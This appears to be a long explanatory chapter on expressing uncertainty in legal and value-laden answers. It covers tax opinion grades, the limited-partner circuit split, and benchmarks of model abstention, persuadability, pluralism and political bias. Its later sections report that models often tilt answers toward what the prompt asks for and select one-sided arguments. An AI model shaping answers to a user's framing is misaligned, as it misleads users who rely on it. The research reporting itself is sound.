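The lowest useful grade is "reasonable basis". According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a position generally reaches this grade if it relies reasonably on at least one recognised legal source, but a "merely arguable" position does not. The next main grade, "substantial authority", requires the sources supporting a position to be substantial compared with those against it. Above that is "more likely than not", followed by "should" and "will", which advisers use for positions they consider strong or almost certain.

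The penalty regulation, eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, gives a probability for only one of its grades, "more likely than not", which means a greater than 50% likelihood that the position would be upheld. Practitioners attach numbers to the other grades, but they don't always agree. The table compares the figures in the Federal Bar Association's *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses*, a presentation by a panel of practitioners, with those in tax lawyer Wood's (2022) *Seven Reasons To Get A Tax Opinion Before You File With IRS*.

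| Grade | Official test | Federal Bar Association panel | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | None | At least 90% | Nearly assured |
| Should | None | At least 70% | About 60% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Weight of sources for and against | At least 40% | About 40% |
| Reasonable basis | Reasonable reliance on one or more sources | At least 20% | Roughly 20% or 25% |

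The panel also lists "realistic possibility of success", at about one in three, which comes from the accounting profession's own standards.

A client who receives a "should" opinion could therefore face a 40% chance of losing on Wood's scale but at most 30% on the panel's. If $100,000 of tax is at stake, the expected loss is $40,000 in the first case and at most $30,000 in the second. An adviser can make the meaning clear by giving a percentage next to the word.

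"More likely than not" is a likelihood, while "substantial authority" is a comparison of the evidence on each side. Under the regulation, there can be substantial authority for more than one position on the same item. Two taxpayers could therefore take opposite positions and both avoid the penalty, although at most one of them can be more likely than not to win. The practitioners' figure of 40% fits this when there are two positions, because both can have at least a 40% chance. But three competing positions could not all have a 40% chance, and the regulation doesn't limit substantial authority to two positions.

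An opinion that gives a position less than an even chance of success can still be useful because of the penalty rules. Suppose a woman owes $60,000 in tax but reports only $40,000 because of a position that a court later rejects. The $20,000 gap counts as substantial because it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, so the penalty is 20% of the gap, or $4,000. If she had substantial authority for the position, she still owes the $20,000 and interest, but not the penalty. If she had only a reasonable basis, she can generally avoid the penalty by disclosing the position on her return. Stricter rules apply to tax shelters.

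The grades also exclude the chance that nobody will check the return. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examined one in 100 returns like hers, a position with a 20% chance in court would survive 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.01 × 0.8). An adviser could tell her that she had a 99% chance of keeping the money, but the position's legal grade would depend on the 20%. A model that gives a legal probability should specify whether it is the chance of winning in court or the chance of never having to go there.

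### How advisers weigh legal sources

To establish substantial authority, an adviser has to weigh sources rather than count them. According to the eCFR text, a source's weight depends on its relevance, persuasiveness and type. A court case carries little weight if its facts differ in an important way from the client's. A source that applies the law to the facts step by step ordinarily carries more weight than one that only states a conclusion.

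A revenue ruling outweighs a private letter ruling because the IRS publishes it as general guidance, whereas a private letter ruling answers one taxpayer's request. Private letter rulings lose weight with age, and those more than ten years old generally get very little. If the IRS has deleted details from the published copy, a private letter ruling counts for less to the extent that those details might have affected the result.

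Textbooks, journal articles and other professionals' opinions do not count as authority, though the cases and rulings they rely on may. A model that found five law firms' articles in favour of a position would still have to check what they cited, because they might all rely on one case that a higher court has since overturned. A position can have substantial authority even if its only support is a well-reasoned reading of the statute.

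The taxpayer's belief that there is substantial authority is irrelevant, because the standard is meant to be objective. Two competent advisers can still weigh the same sources differently, and the regulation has no formula for combining them.

### Reasoned opinions, "would" and "should"

A lawyer can simply state the conclusion when a statute or a binding case clearly answers a question. When nothing settles it, lawyers often write a reasoned opinion, which sets out the arguments and explains how a court is likely to rule. Wood thinks most of a good tax opinion should be an even-handed analysis of the facts and the law, including the authorities against the client, though clients may prefer a one-sided opinion to one that seems "wishy-washy".

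Outside tax law, lawyers often end a reasoned opinion by writing that a court "would hold" or "should hold" something. Many treat "would" as firmer, but they disagree about how much doubt "should" adds. "Should" can also mean either that a court will probably decide this way or that it ought to. A lawyer may believe that the best argument favours a client and still expect the court to reject it. A model can express both judgments by writing, "I think this is the better reading of the statute, but the court will probably disagree."

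Readers sometimes need more certainty than a hedged opinion offers. Suppose a company transfers a portfolio of loans to another business and wants to remove them from its accounts. Its auditors need to know whether the company's creditors could still claim the loans if it went bankrupt, so they ask for a lawyer's letter. A superseded version of US auditing guidance, available from the audit regulator PCAOB (2001), lists phrases that make such a letter unpersuasive as evidence, including "it appears", "more likely than not" and "should be considered a sale".

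The accounting rule required the loans to be presumptively beyond the creditors' reach, even in bankruptcy. A letter that said "more likely than not" could leave an almost 50% chance that the creditors would get the loans. The same phrase is enough to protect most taxpayers from a penalty, so whether a level of confidence is high enough depends on what the reader will use the letter for.

Advisers also have duties to tell clients about these risks. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to give candid advice. According to The Tax Adviser, Treasury regulations called Circular 230 require tax practitioners to tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply to a position and whether disclosing it would avoid them. Someone who prepares a return with an unreasonable position can be fined too, normally the greater of $1,000 or half the income from the work. This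 gives preparers a reason not to grade a weak position too generously.

### When courts disagree

In the United States, a regional federal appeals court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region, so two appeals courts can read the same statute differently until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter. A dispute over self-employment tax shows how hard such a disagreement can be to describe.

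The tax code exempts a limited partner's share of a partnership's profits from self-employment tax, but not guaranteed payments for services. Traditionally, a limited partner invests in a business without running it and isn't personally liable for its debts. Some people with that title now do much of the business's work. In one case, the IRS raised a firm's self-employment earnings for a single year from $0 to $7,372,756, according to a January 2026 opinion from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

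Courts have given at least three answers to the question of who counts as a limited partner:

- In 2023, the Tax Court, which hears disputes with the IRS, said that the exemption covers only passive investors.
- In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit said that it covers any partner in a limited partnership who has limited liability.
- In August 2026, the same court withdrew that opinion. Its replacement defines a limited partner as one who plays "no significant role in managing or running a business", as KPMG (2026) reports.

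Specialists disagree about what the August ruling means. Troutman's *Fifth Circuit Narrows, but Preserves, Taxpayer-Favorable Ruling on Limited Partner Exception* (2026) presents it as still good for taxpayers, while another law firm, Proskauer, thinks it is ambiguous but appears to favour the IRS. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, then reached a similar conclusion in another case. Law360's *2nd Circ. Forges Own Path In Limited Partner Tax Ruling* reports that practitioners see a split between the two appeals courts, but Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *Payroll Taxes Part IV* (2026) calls the law "suddenly consistent". A model that reported only "a circuit split" would leave out that lawyers disagree about whether there is one.

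Alvarez & Marsal's *Limited Partners! Part Deux* (2026) notes that the August ruling was also a 2–1 decision. A published dissent isn't binding, but it shows that a judge who heard the case disagreed, and it gives other courts an argument to adopt. The dissent matters more to a client whose case might reach another appeals court than to one who lives in Texas.

When courts split in this way, a case counts as authority under the penalty regulation wherever the taxpayer lives. But a binding ruling from the taxpayer's own appeals court is enough to give the position it supports substantial authority. An appeals court elsewhere does not overrule a Tax Court decision for that taxpayer unless the Tax Court adopts the new view.

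Timing also matters, because a taxpayer can avoid the penalty by having substantial authority either when filing the return or on the last day of the tax year. A partner in Texas who claimed the exemption in April 2026 could point to the January opinion, which the court had not yet withdrawn. The partner might now owe the tax but would have a good argument against the penalty. An answer about unsettled law therefore needs to state the date and jurisdiction it applies to, as well as how strong the legal support is.

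### Not knowing the law and law that has no settled answer

Someone who says "I'm not sure what the law is" may mean that they haven't found the answer or that no court or legislature has settled it. In the first case, the client should pay for more research or ask a specialist. In the second, more research can only clarify the dispute, and the client has to decide how much risk to take. After only a brief search, a model should say "I found no case on this." It should say "no court has decided this" only when it has good grounds.

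*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) examines the first problem. Models were given excerpts from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (the legal point it decided) removed, and had to pick the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these".

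Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38–86% of those questions. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, was the most cautious model and picked one in 30%. But Jev also rejected all the holdings in 26% of the questions where the right one was present, while the text-generating models did this less than 8% of the time. Demir argues that accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts both errors equally. A wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary "none of these" only means an extra search for the lawyer.

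These questions had a right answer, even when it wasn't on the list. Philosophers of law disagree about whether hard cases have one. Ronald Dworkin argued that they do in principle, and that judges can find it by interpreting the law properly. Legal realists and their successors replied that rules and principles often leave more than one result open. An adviser doesn't have to settle this debate, because even if Dworkin was right, the client can't look up the answer before a court rules.

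*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) describes a related problem for programs that learn from past cases. If a lawsuit settles, nobody finds out what the court would have decided, and if the loser doesn't appeal, nobody finds out whether a higher court would have agreed. The outcome the program should learn from is then unknown, whether or not the law had a right answer.

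Steging and Zbiegień tested this with cases about the right to a fair trial at the European Court of Human Rights. A seven-judge Chamber normally decides a case, and a 17-judge Grand Chamber reviews only a few. To predict the Grand Chamber's decisions, Steging and Zbiegień tried nine ways of handling the Chamber's cases in training. One method counted a case as a violation if at least one judge voted to find one. Another used only the unanimous cases.

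For one case, the average predicted score for a violation was 0.93 with the first method and 0.02 with the second. The facts and the type of model were the same, so the difference came from assumptions that nobody can check. The models were poor at predicting the Grand Chamber's decisions, which may have made their scores less stable, and the test set had only 34 such decisions. But a user who saw only "93%" would not know that another defensible method gave 2%.

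### How well anyone can predict a lawsuit

Lawyers often have to forecast the result of a case so that a client can decide whether to settle. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which lawyers and their clients tended to be overconfident, and those who rejected settlement offers often did worse at trial. There is much less research on how clients understand a lawyer's "should" or "substantial authority", so explaining such terms is safer than assuming clients will read them as intended.

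Lera and colleagues measured how predictable lawsuits are, using 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. A language model extracted information from each filing, and a statistical model then estimated how likely the plaintiff was to win, lose or settle. This second model used only what was on the record at that point, including the outcomes of similar earlier cases. The researchers trained it on older cases and tested it on newer ones.

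Its most likely outcome was correct for 61% of the filings, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time, but it did so for only about one filing in 20. Injury and other tort cases were the easiest to predict, and disputes over business, property and intellectual property were among the hardest.

The researchers also compared this model with a simpler one that knew only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties. When the two disagreed about the most predictable cases, the fuller model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the least predictable cases, they had about the same accuracy. After adjusting for the length of the case, the researchers found that forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated.

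This could mean that the law left those cases open or, as Lera and colleagues point out, that the deciding facts were missing from the record, such as a damaging email that the parties know about but nobody has filed. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the "least predictable" cases were defined as the ones the fuller model could not predict with confidence. Still, the results show that a general figure for accuracy can mislead a client, because a forecaster that is right 61% of the time overall may be highly reliable in some cases and very unreliable in others.

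### Tests of models on unsettled law

Few tests examine how language models handle legal questions on which experts disagree. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took its questions from 500 US appeals court decisions with a dissent. A model summarised the facts and the best arguments on each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models, now long out of date, then chose which party should win. Each answered every question 20 times, on settings meant to make its answers as consistent as possible.

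| Model | Questions on which it changed its answer | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A client who asked only once would have received a competent argument for one side, with no sign that asking again might have produced the opposite answer.

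Asking a model the same question several times can therefore reveal that the question is close, but consistent answers don't show that the law is settled. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost 90% of these questions, even though judges had split on every one. It agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance.

Newer models have also struggled to judge such cases independently of how well each side argues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 split decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each advocate argued either side at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments should have chosen each advocate about half the time. The measure of persuadability for a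 pair of advocates is:

persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. This is the difference between the stronger advocate's 75% win rate and 50%. The average across all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate typically won about 58–70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials.

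Some persuasion is desirable, because a judge should respond to better arguments. A low score may only mean that the judge can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. But a client who gives a model a polished account of one side should be wary of a favourable answer. Asking the model to write the best case for the other side first may help, though this experiment did not test that.

Both tests made the models choose a winner, so neither shows whether a model would say that the law was unsettled if it were free to. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it grades open-ended answers to 500 legal tasks against criteria written by lawyers. GPT-5 scored highest on the "Handling Uncertainty" criteria, but these are mainly about incomplete or unclear facts, and a model could do well on them without describing a split between courts. The best overall score on the hardest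 legal tasks was 0.37 out of 1, though newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. There seems to be no published test of whether a model can recognise an unsettled point, report the authorities on each side and give its conclusion a suitable grade of confidence.

### A sample answer

Suppose a limited partner in an Illinois investment firm asks whether her share of the profits is exempt from self-employment tax. She has limited liability and advises on a few deals a year, but she doesn't run the business. A poor answer would be: "This is a complex and evolving area, and courts have taken different views. You may wish to consult a tax professional." A better one would be:

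"You can reasonably claim the exemption, but you could lose if the IRS challenges it. The tax code exempts a limited partner's share of the profits, and courts disagree about who counts as a limited partner. In 2023, the Tax Court said in *Soroban* that only passive investors do, and your work on deals may mean you aren't one. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected that test in *K Alain*, with one judge dissenting. It said a limited partner is someone with no significant role in managing or running the business, which seems to describe you. The Second Circuit has since reached a similar conclusion, but neither ruling is binding in Illinois.

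"I think you have substantial authority for claiming the exemption, meaning that the sources on your side are strong compared with those against you. You should avoid the 20% penalty for understating your tax even if you lose, but you would still owe the tax and interest. I wouldn't say you are more likely than not to win, because the Tax Court could apply its own stricter test. Your position would be weaker if you vote on investments or manage staff, so I need to know if you do either. The First Circuit was still considering a similar case in late October, and its ruling could change this assessment."

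If she lived in Texas, the model could give her position a higher grade, because *K Alain* is binding there. A model that didn't know where she lived should ask before giving a grade.

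## Answering questions that turn on values or interpretation

A tax adviser can tell a client how likely a position is to survive in court, but only the client can decide whether the saving is worth the risk. Many questions combine facts and values like this. A model can answer them by reporting the facts and how uncertain they are, then explaining how the best choice depends on what the person cares about.

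### Separating the facts from the values

Suppose someone asks, "Should our town lower its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour?" The best estimate is that the lower limit would prevent two serious injuries a year and cost each of the town's 20,000 drivers two hours a year, or 40,000 hours in total. Better research could correct these figures. But no research could show how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, and the choice depends on that:

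support the lower limit if hours worth accepting per injury prevented > 40,000 ÷ 2 = 20,000

Someone who would accept 30,000 hours of delay to prevent one serious injury should support the change, and someone who would accept only 10,000 should oppose it, even if they agree on every fact. Few people think in such units, so a model could put the choice in more familiar terms:

"The lower limit would probably prevent about two serious injuries a year and take about two hours a year from each driver. Whether to support it depends on whether you think preventing one serious injury justifies asking every driver in town to give up an hour."

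The person's values also determine whether the factual uncertainty matters. If the lower limit might prevent one to four injuries, the cut-off could be anywhere from 40,000 hours per injury down to 10,000. Someone who would accept 50,000 hours per injury should support the change whatever the true figure is, and someone who would accept only 5,000 should oppose it. More research would help only people whose figure is between 10,000 and 40,000.

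Facts and values are hard to separate completely. Whether a road is "safe" depends both on how often people get hurt there and on how much risk is acceptable. A model that counts only injuries and hours when assessing the road leaves out other things people may care about, such as noise and whether parents would let their children walk to school. The model can reduce these problems by giving the injury rate instead of calling the road safe, and by asking what else matters to the person.

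### Expected choiceworthiness

People may also be unsure of their own values. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose handling this much like uncertainty about facts. A person gives each moral theory a credence, which is the probability that it is correct. Each theory also assigns every option a "choiceworthiness", a number for how strong the moral reasons are for or against it. Where the theories' numbers are comparable, the person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

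expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the option under that theory)

For example, a man promised his dying uncle that he would spend an inheritance on restoring the uncle's boat, but he now thinks a hospital could do more good with the money. He is 70% confident that only consequences matter and 30% confident that a promise binds him even when breaking it would do more good.

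| Option | If only consequences matter (70%) | If promises bind (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the boat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give to the hospital | +10 | −30 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 |

He should keep his promise to restore the boat, even though he thinks giving the money away is probably right. Breaking the promise would be a serious wrong if promises bind, and that risk outweighs the more likely but smaller benefit of giving.

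This result depends on putting both theories on one scale, but neither theory contains a rule for converting its units into the other's. If we double the numbers for the first theory, giving is still better than restoring the boat under that theory. But the expected choiceworthiness of giving becomes 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = +5, so the man should now give the money to the hospital.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think some theories can be compared. For those that cannot, they suggest rescaling the scores so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread across the options. When there are only two options, the one favored by the more probable theory is then always chosen, so the man would give to the hospital. Rescaling removes the arbitrary choice of units, but it also discards any information about whether the decision matters much more under one theory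 than under the other.

A very unlikely theory can also dominate the calculation. If the man gave 1% credence to a theory under which breaking a promise scored −10,000, that theory alone would subtract 100 from the expected choiceworthiness of giving.

A model using this method to advise someone should use that person's credences, not its own. Even without reliable numbers, the method suggests a useful question for the man: "If promises do bind you, how bad would it be to break this one?"

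### Interpretive uncertainty

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, accept that mathematical methods like this give individuals a principled way to decide, but object that such methods favour reaching an answer over continuing a conversation. They think moral understanding often begins with unease, which people turn into a clear position by talking to each other. Turning the unease into numbers too early could prevent that conversation.

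They also argue that professionals often face interpretive (or "hermeneutic") uncertainty, where a situation has more than one legitimate reading.

Their main example is a patient who often visits a doctor with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system could estimate the probability of various medical conditions, but the doctor also has to decide how to interpret symptoms that psychological trauma may have affected, what to write in the patient's records, and whether to ask about abuse directly despite the risks of disclosure.

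Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the system could invite the doctor to look further, with a message such as "This consultation pattern warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms". It could also suggest giving the patient more time to talk. They argue that numbers direct attention to particular measurements, while messages like this one help the doctor consider other explanations. If doctors relied only on numbers, they might gradually lose the ability to notice such situations.

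Another example is feedback on a student's essay about religious themes in literature. A system could ask open-ended questions instead of calling the essay biased, and use a "contestability indicator" to show which comments concern technical writing problems and which rest on an interpretation that people from different cultures might dispute. The student could then correct a grammatical error but argue with a comment about what a religious symbol means.

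Delacroix and colleagues want professions to develop these categories themselves, because the right way to express interpretive uncertainty depends on professional norms that change. For suspected abuse, a group of doctors, ethicists and patient advocates might agree on when a system should raise a concern and what it should say, then revise these rules with experience. The group would decide the rules together, and individual doctors could not adjust them. Delacroix and colleagues acknowledge that this process would take time, while organisations usually adopt AI to save time.

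*Beyond Quantification* does not test its argument, and there are several reasons to doubt its conclusions. Whether someone is abusing the patient is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, and its probability matters. A doctor might respond differently if one in 50 patients with this pattern of visits were experiencing abuse than if half of them were, but the suggested message would be the same in both cases. The message also doesn't mention abuse, so a busy doctor might miss the point, although there could be a good reason for discretion if an abusive partner might see the screen.

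The conversation also has to end, because the doctor must either ask about abuse during the appointment or let the patient leave. Either way, the doctor gives some weight to the risks of asking and of staying silent. Supporters of calculation could add that stating these weights makes them easier to challenge, and that people can revise them after talking.

Leaving the categories to professions could also protect a profession's existing mistakes. Including patient advocates might help, but nobody has shown that it would.

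A system can combine the two approaches. If good research supported the figure, it could write: "About one in five patients with this pattern of visits is experiencing abuse. If you can see the patient alone, consider asking whether they feel safe at home. Before you record the answer, consider who can read these notes." This tells the doctor how likely abuse is and lets the doctor decide whether to ask and what to record. A trial could compare how often doctors identified abuse, and how patients fared, with each kind of message.

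### Overton pluralism

When people disagree about values, a model can describe the range of their views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced Overton pluralism, the aim of setting out all the reasonable views on a question in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) contrasts this aim with two others, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would describe the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. Under "steerable pluralism", a user could have the model answer from a perspective that prioritises people with limited mobility. Under "distributional pluralism", the model would give each answer as often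 as people in some population do, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. That could help simulate a survey, but a user who asked once might see only one view.

The original definition counts a view as "reasonable" if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. On a factual question, the second criterion could treat a popular error as reasonable and create false balance, which is another reason to settle the factual part of a question separately.

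Wu and Bodhwani give two measures for checking an answer against a list of views that people actually hold or consider defensible:

coverage = listed views that the answer includes ÷ all listed views

validity = listed views that the answer includes ÷ all views that the answer includes

Suppose the town's residents hold five views about the speed limit. One answer presents four of them and nothing else, so its coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 80% and its validity is 100%. Another presents all five along with seven that nobody holds, so its coverage is 100% but its validity is 5 ÷ 12 = 42%. A test that measured only coverage would score the second answer higher, even though nobody holds most of the views in it.

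Counting distinct views is difficult because a model can inflate its list by rewording one view several times. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates before counting. Models may do this poorly, since leading models tended to overestimate the number of different opinions in tests for *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from real arguments. The score's validity also depends on who made the reference list, because an answer loses marks for including a real view that the list omits.

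### How many views models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eight models, since overtaken by newer ones, covered the views of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions about values. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, then rated how well each model's answer represented their perspective and voted on other participants' opinions.

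The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a view as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions.

On gun control, for example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views. An answer that represented only the 61% of participants who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. They also calculated a weighted score, which counts each view by the share of people who hold it, so the same answer would get 0.66. The unweighted score is better for detecting when a model leaves out minority views, while the weighted score prevents a few rare views from having too much influence.

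The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view on every question would have scored 0.169, so the models typically covered more than one. But on the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical model that always covered just the largest group's view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may share a view but disagree about whether an answer represents it. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models had represented it, the unweighted score was only 0.687.

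OvertonScore measures coverage but not validity, so a model wouldn't lose marks for adding invented views unless they made participants feel less well represented.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher OvertonScores had tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study (the correlation between pluralism and perceived neutrality was −0.41). A bland answer might seem neutral because it leaves out minority views. But the comparison covered only seven models and 15 questions, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

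### Training models to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several views without the user having to ask. They used a dataset of everyday situations, each with a list of perspectives that a machine had written and people had reviewed. During training, another program compared the views in the model's answer with those on the list, matching each to at most one. The reward had three parts:

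reward = (weight × coverage) + (weight × distinct views ÷ all views in the answer) + up to 0.2 for correct formatting

The second part discourages a model from repeating one view in different words. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, averaged 27.2 out of 100 for coverage on test questions when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 when the prompt didn't ask for them.

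The reward does not include validity, though. A model that added seven invented views to an answer would not be penalized as long as they were all different, and one might match the list by chance. The model's initial behavior may have limited such padding, but a reward that included validity would discourage it directly. The machine-written lists also only roughly reflect what people believe.

### Answers that both sides approve of

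Adding another view does not always improve an answer, because each view adds length and may annoy people who disagree with it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to OvertonScore in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They propose judging political answers by whether people on opposing sides approve of them.

One definition of a neutral answer has two steps. The first discards any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second chooses the remaining answer with the most equal approval. Suppose one answer wins approval from 60% of each side, another from 70% of each side, and a third from 85% of one side and 50% of the other. The first step discards the 60% answer because the 70% answer has more approval on both sides. The second step chooses the 70% answer over the third because its approval is more equal.

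Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 American policy issues that turn mainly on values, such as abortion and immigration. They took 200 questions, ranging from neutral to strongly one-sided, from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five were different models' default answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and acknowledged the tradeoffs in a sentence. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions and each rated four answers.

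The balanced answers most often came closest to the definition of neutrality. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than five percentage points on average. People's approval of them was, on average, less than ten points lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. Most people therefore seem willing to accept an answer that also presents views they oppose.

The models' default answers did less well. Those from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from liberals on average, but Grok's did not overall. Every model's answers to emotionally or politically charged questions got less approval than its answers to neutral ones.

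A model could win both sides' approval by leaving out facts that either dislikes, so approval doesn't measure accuracy. This test therefore suits the part of a question that depends on values, and the facts would still need a separate check.

### How easily models take a side

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely gave balanced answers when a prompt stated a belief and asked a question about it. The researchers gave six models 160 such prompts about ten topics, including abortion, the Second World War and the angles of a triangle. The share of balanced responses ranged from 0% to 11% across topics and models, and was zero in most cases.

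But the prompts told the models to answer "Yes or No" and then explain briefly, so the models would have had to ignore an instruction to give a balanced answer. On some topics, such as the triangle, a balanced answer would also have been wrong. The explanations are better evidence of one-sidedness, because the models could have mentioned opposing arguments in them. On questions of opinion, the models tended to select arguments supporting the answer they had given.

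Half of the prompts also asked the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the user's belief. The models then gave the "yes" or "no" that matched this request from 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 84% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time, where 50% would mean the request had no effect. When the user only stated a belief, the models agreed with it 47–57% of the time, so the belief alone had little influence.

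A user's beliefs may have more influence on a model's answers to open-ended questions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' free-form answers with the views people expressed in real discussions. Models covered fewer of those views when given the user's beliefs.

### Company rules and tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to give balanced answers to contested questions by default. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT should be objective, especially where political, cultural or ideological views compete, and should help users explore several perspectives. OpenAI also encourages the model to answer sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

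OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets detailed rules for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the February 2025 version's headings, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but they mention no change to the rules on political balance.

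Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should usually provide one that the position's supporters would recognise as their own. Anthropic has also trained Claude to avoid giving personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. These standards cover Anthropic's own products, and businesses that build on Claude can choose others.

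Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A model scores well on even-handedness if it gives both requests similar depth, engagement and evidence. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The table shows the results for four other models, all since overtaken.

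| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A model can treat both sides equally and still give each user only one side. For example, it would pass the test of even-handedness if it wrote equally persuasive essays for opposing sides, even if neither essay mentioned a counterargument. Leaving out counterarguments is reasonable when a user asks for a persuasive essay, but not when they are trying to make up their mind.

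OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 questions on 100 topics to look for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully than the other. A model that expressed the same kind of personal opinion to both sides would lose marks on this test but could pass Anthropic's.

Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for hiding important details, leaving terms such as "bias" poorly defined, relying on an American left–right scale and not asking people to judge the answers. The first criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that its test focused on American politics and on single replies instead of whole conversations. The test also compared models under different settings and used Claude to grade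 its own answers, although GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time.

Claude models scored about 95% for even-handedness, but in the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals approved of Claude's default answers more than conservatives did. Both results can be true, because a model can write equally good essays for two sides when asked and still lean towards one when answering an ordinary question. The two tests also used different versions of Claude.

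Companies have political and commercial reasons to seem neutral. In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that training Claude to respect "traditional values" aligns it with current American political demands. Standards of balance may therefore change with the government or the country, and a high score on one company's test doesn't prove that its standard is the right one.

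### Whether a model should give its own view

Even after a balanced answer, a user may ask, "What would you choose?" The main argument against answering is the model's influence. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes, in one case when nobody intended to persuade them. A widely used model could push millions of people in the same direction on an issue like abortion, while a friend's opinion reaches a few people, who also hear other opinions.

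A model also can't earn trust in its values the way it can in its forecasts. Events can show whether its injury forecasts are calibrated, but not whether it puts the right value on an hour of delay. If a model's answer changes when the user asks for supporting reasons instead of opposing ones, as Adas and colleagues found it often did, its "own view" may partly reflect how the user asked.

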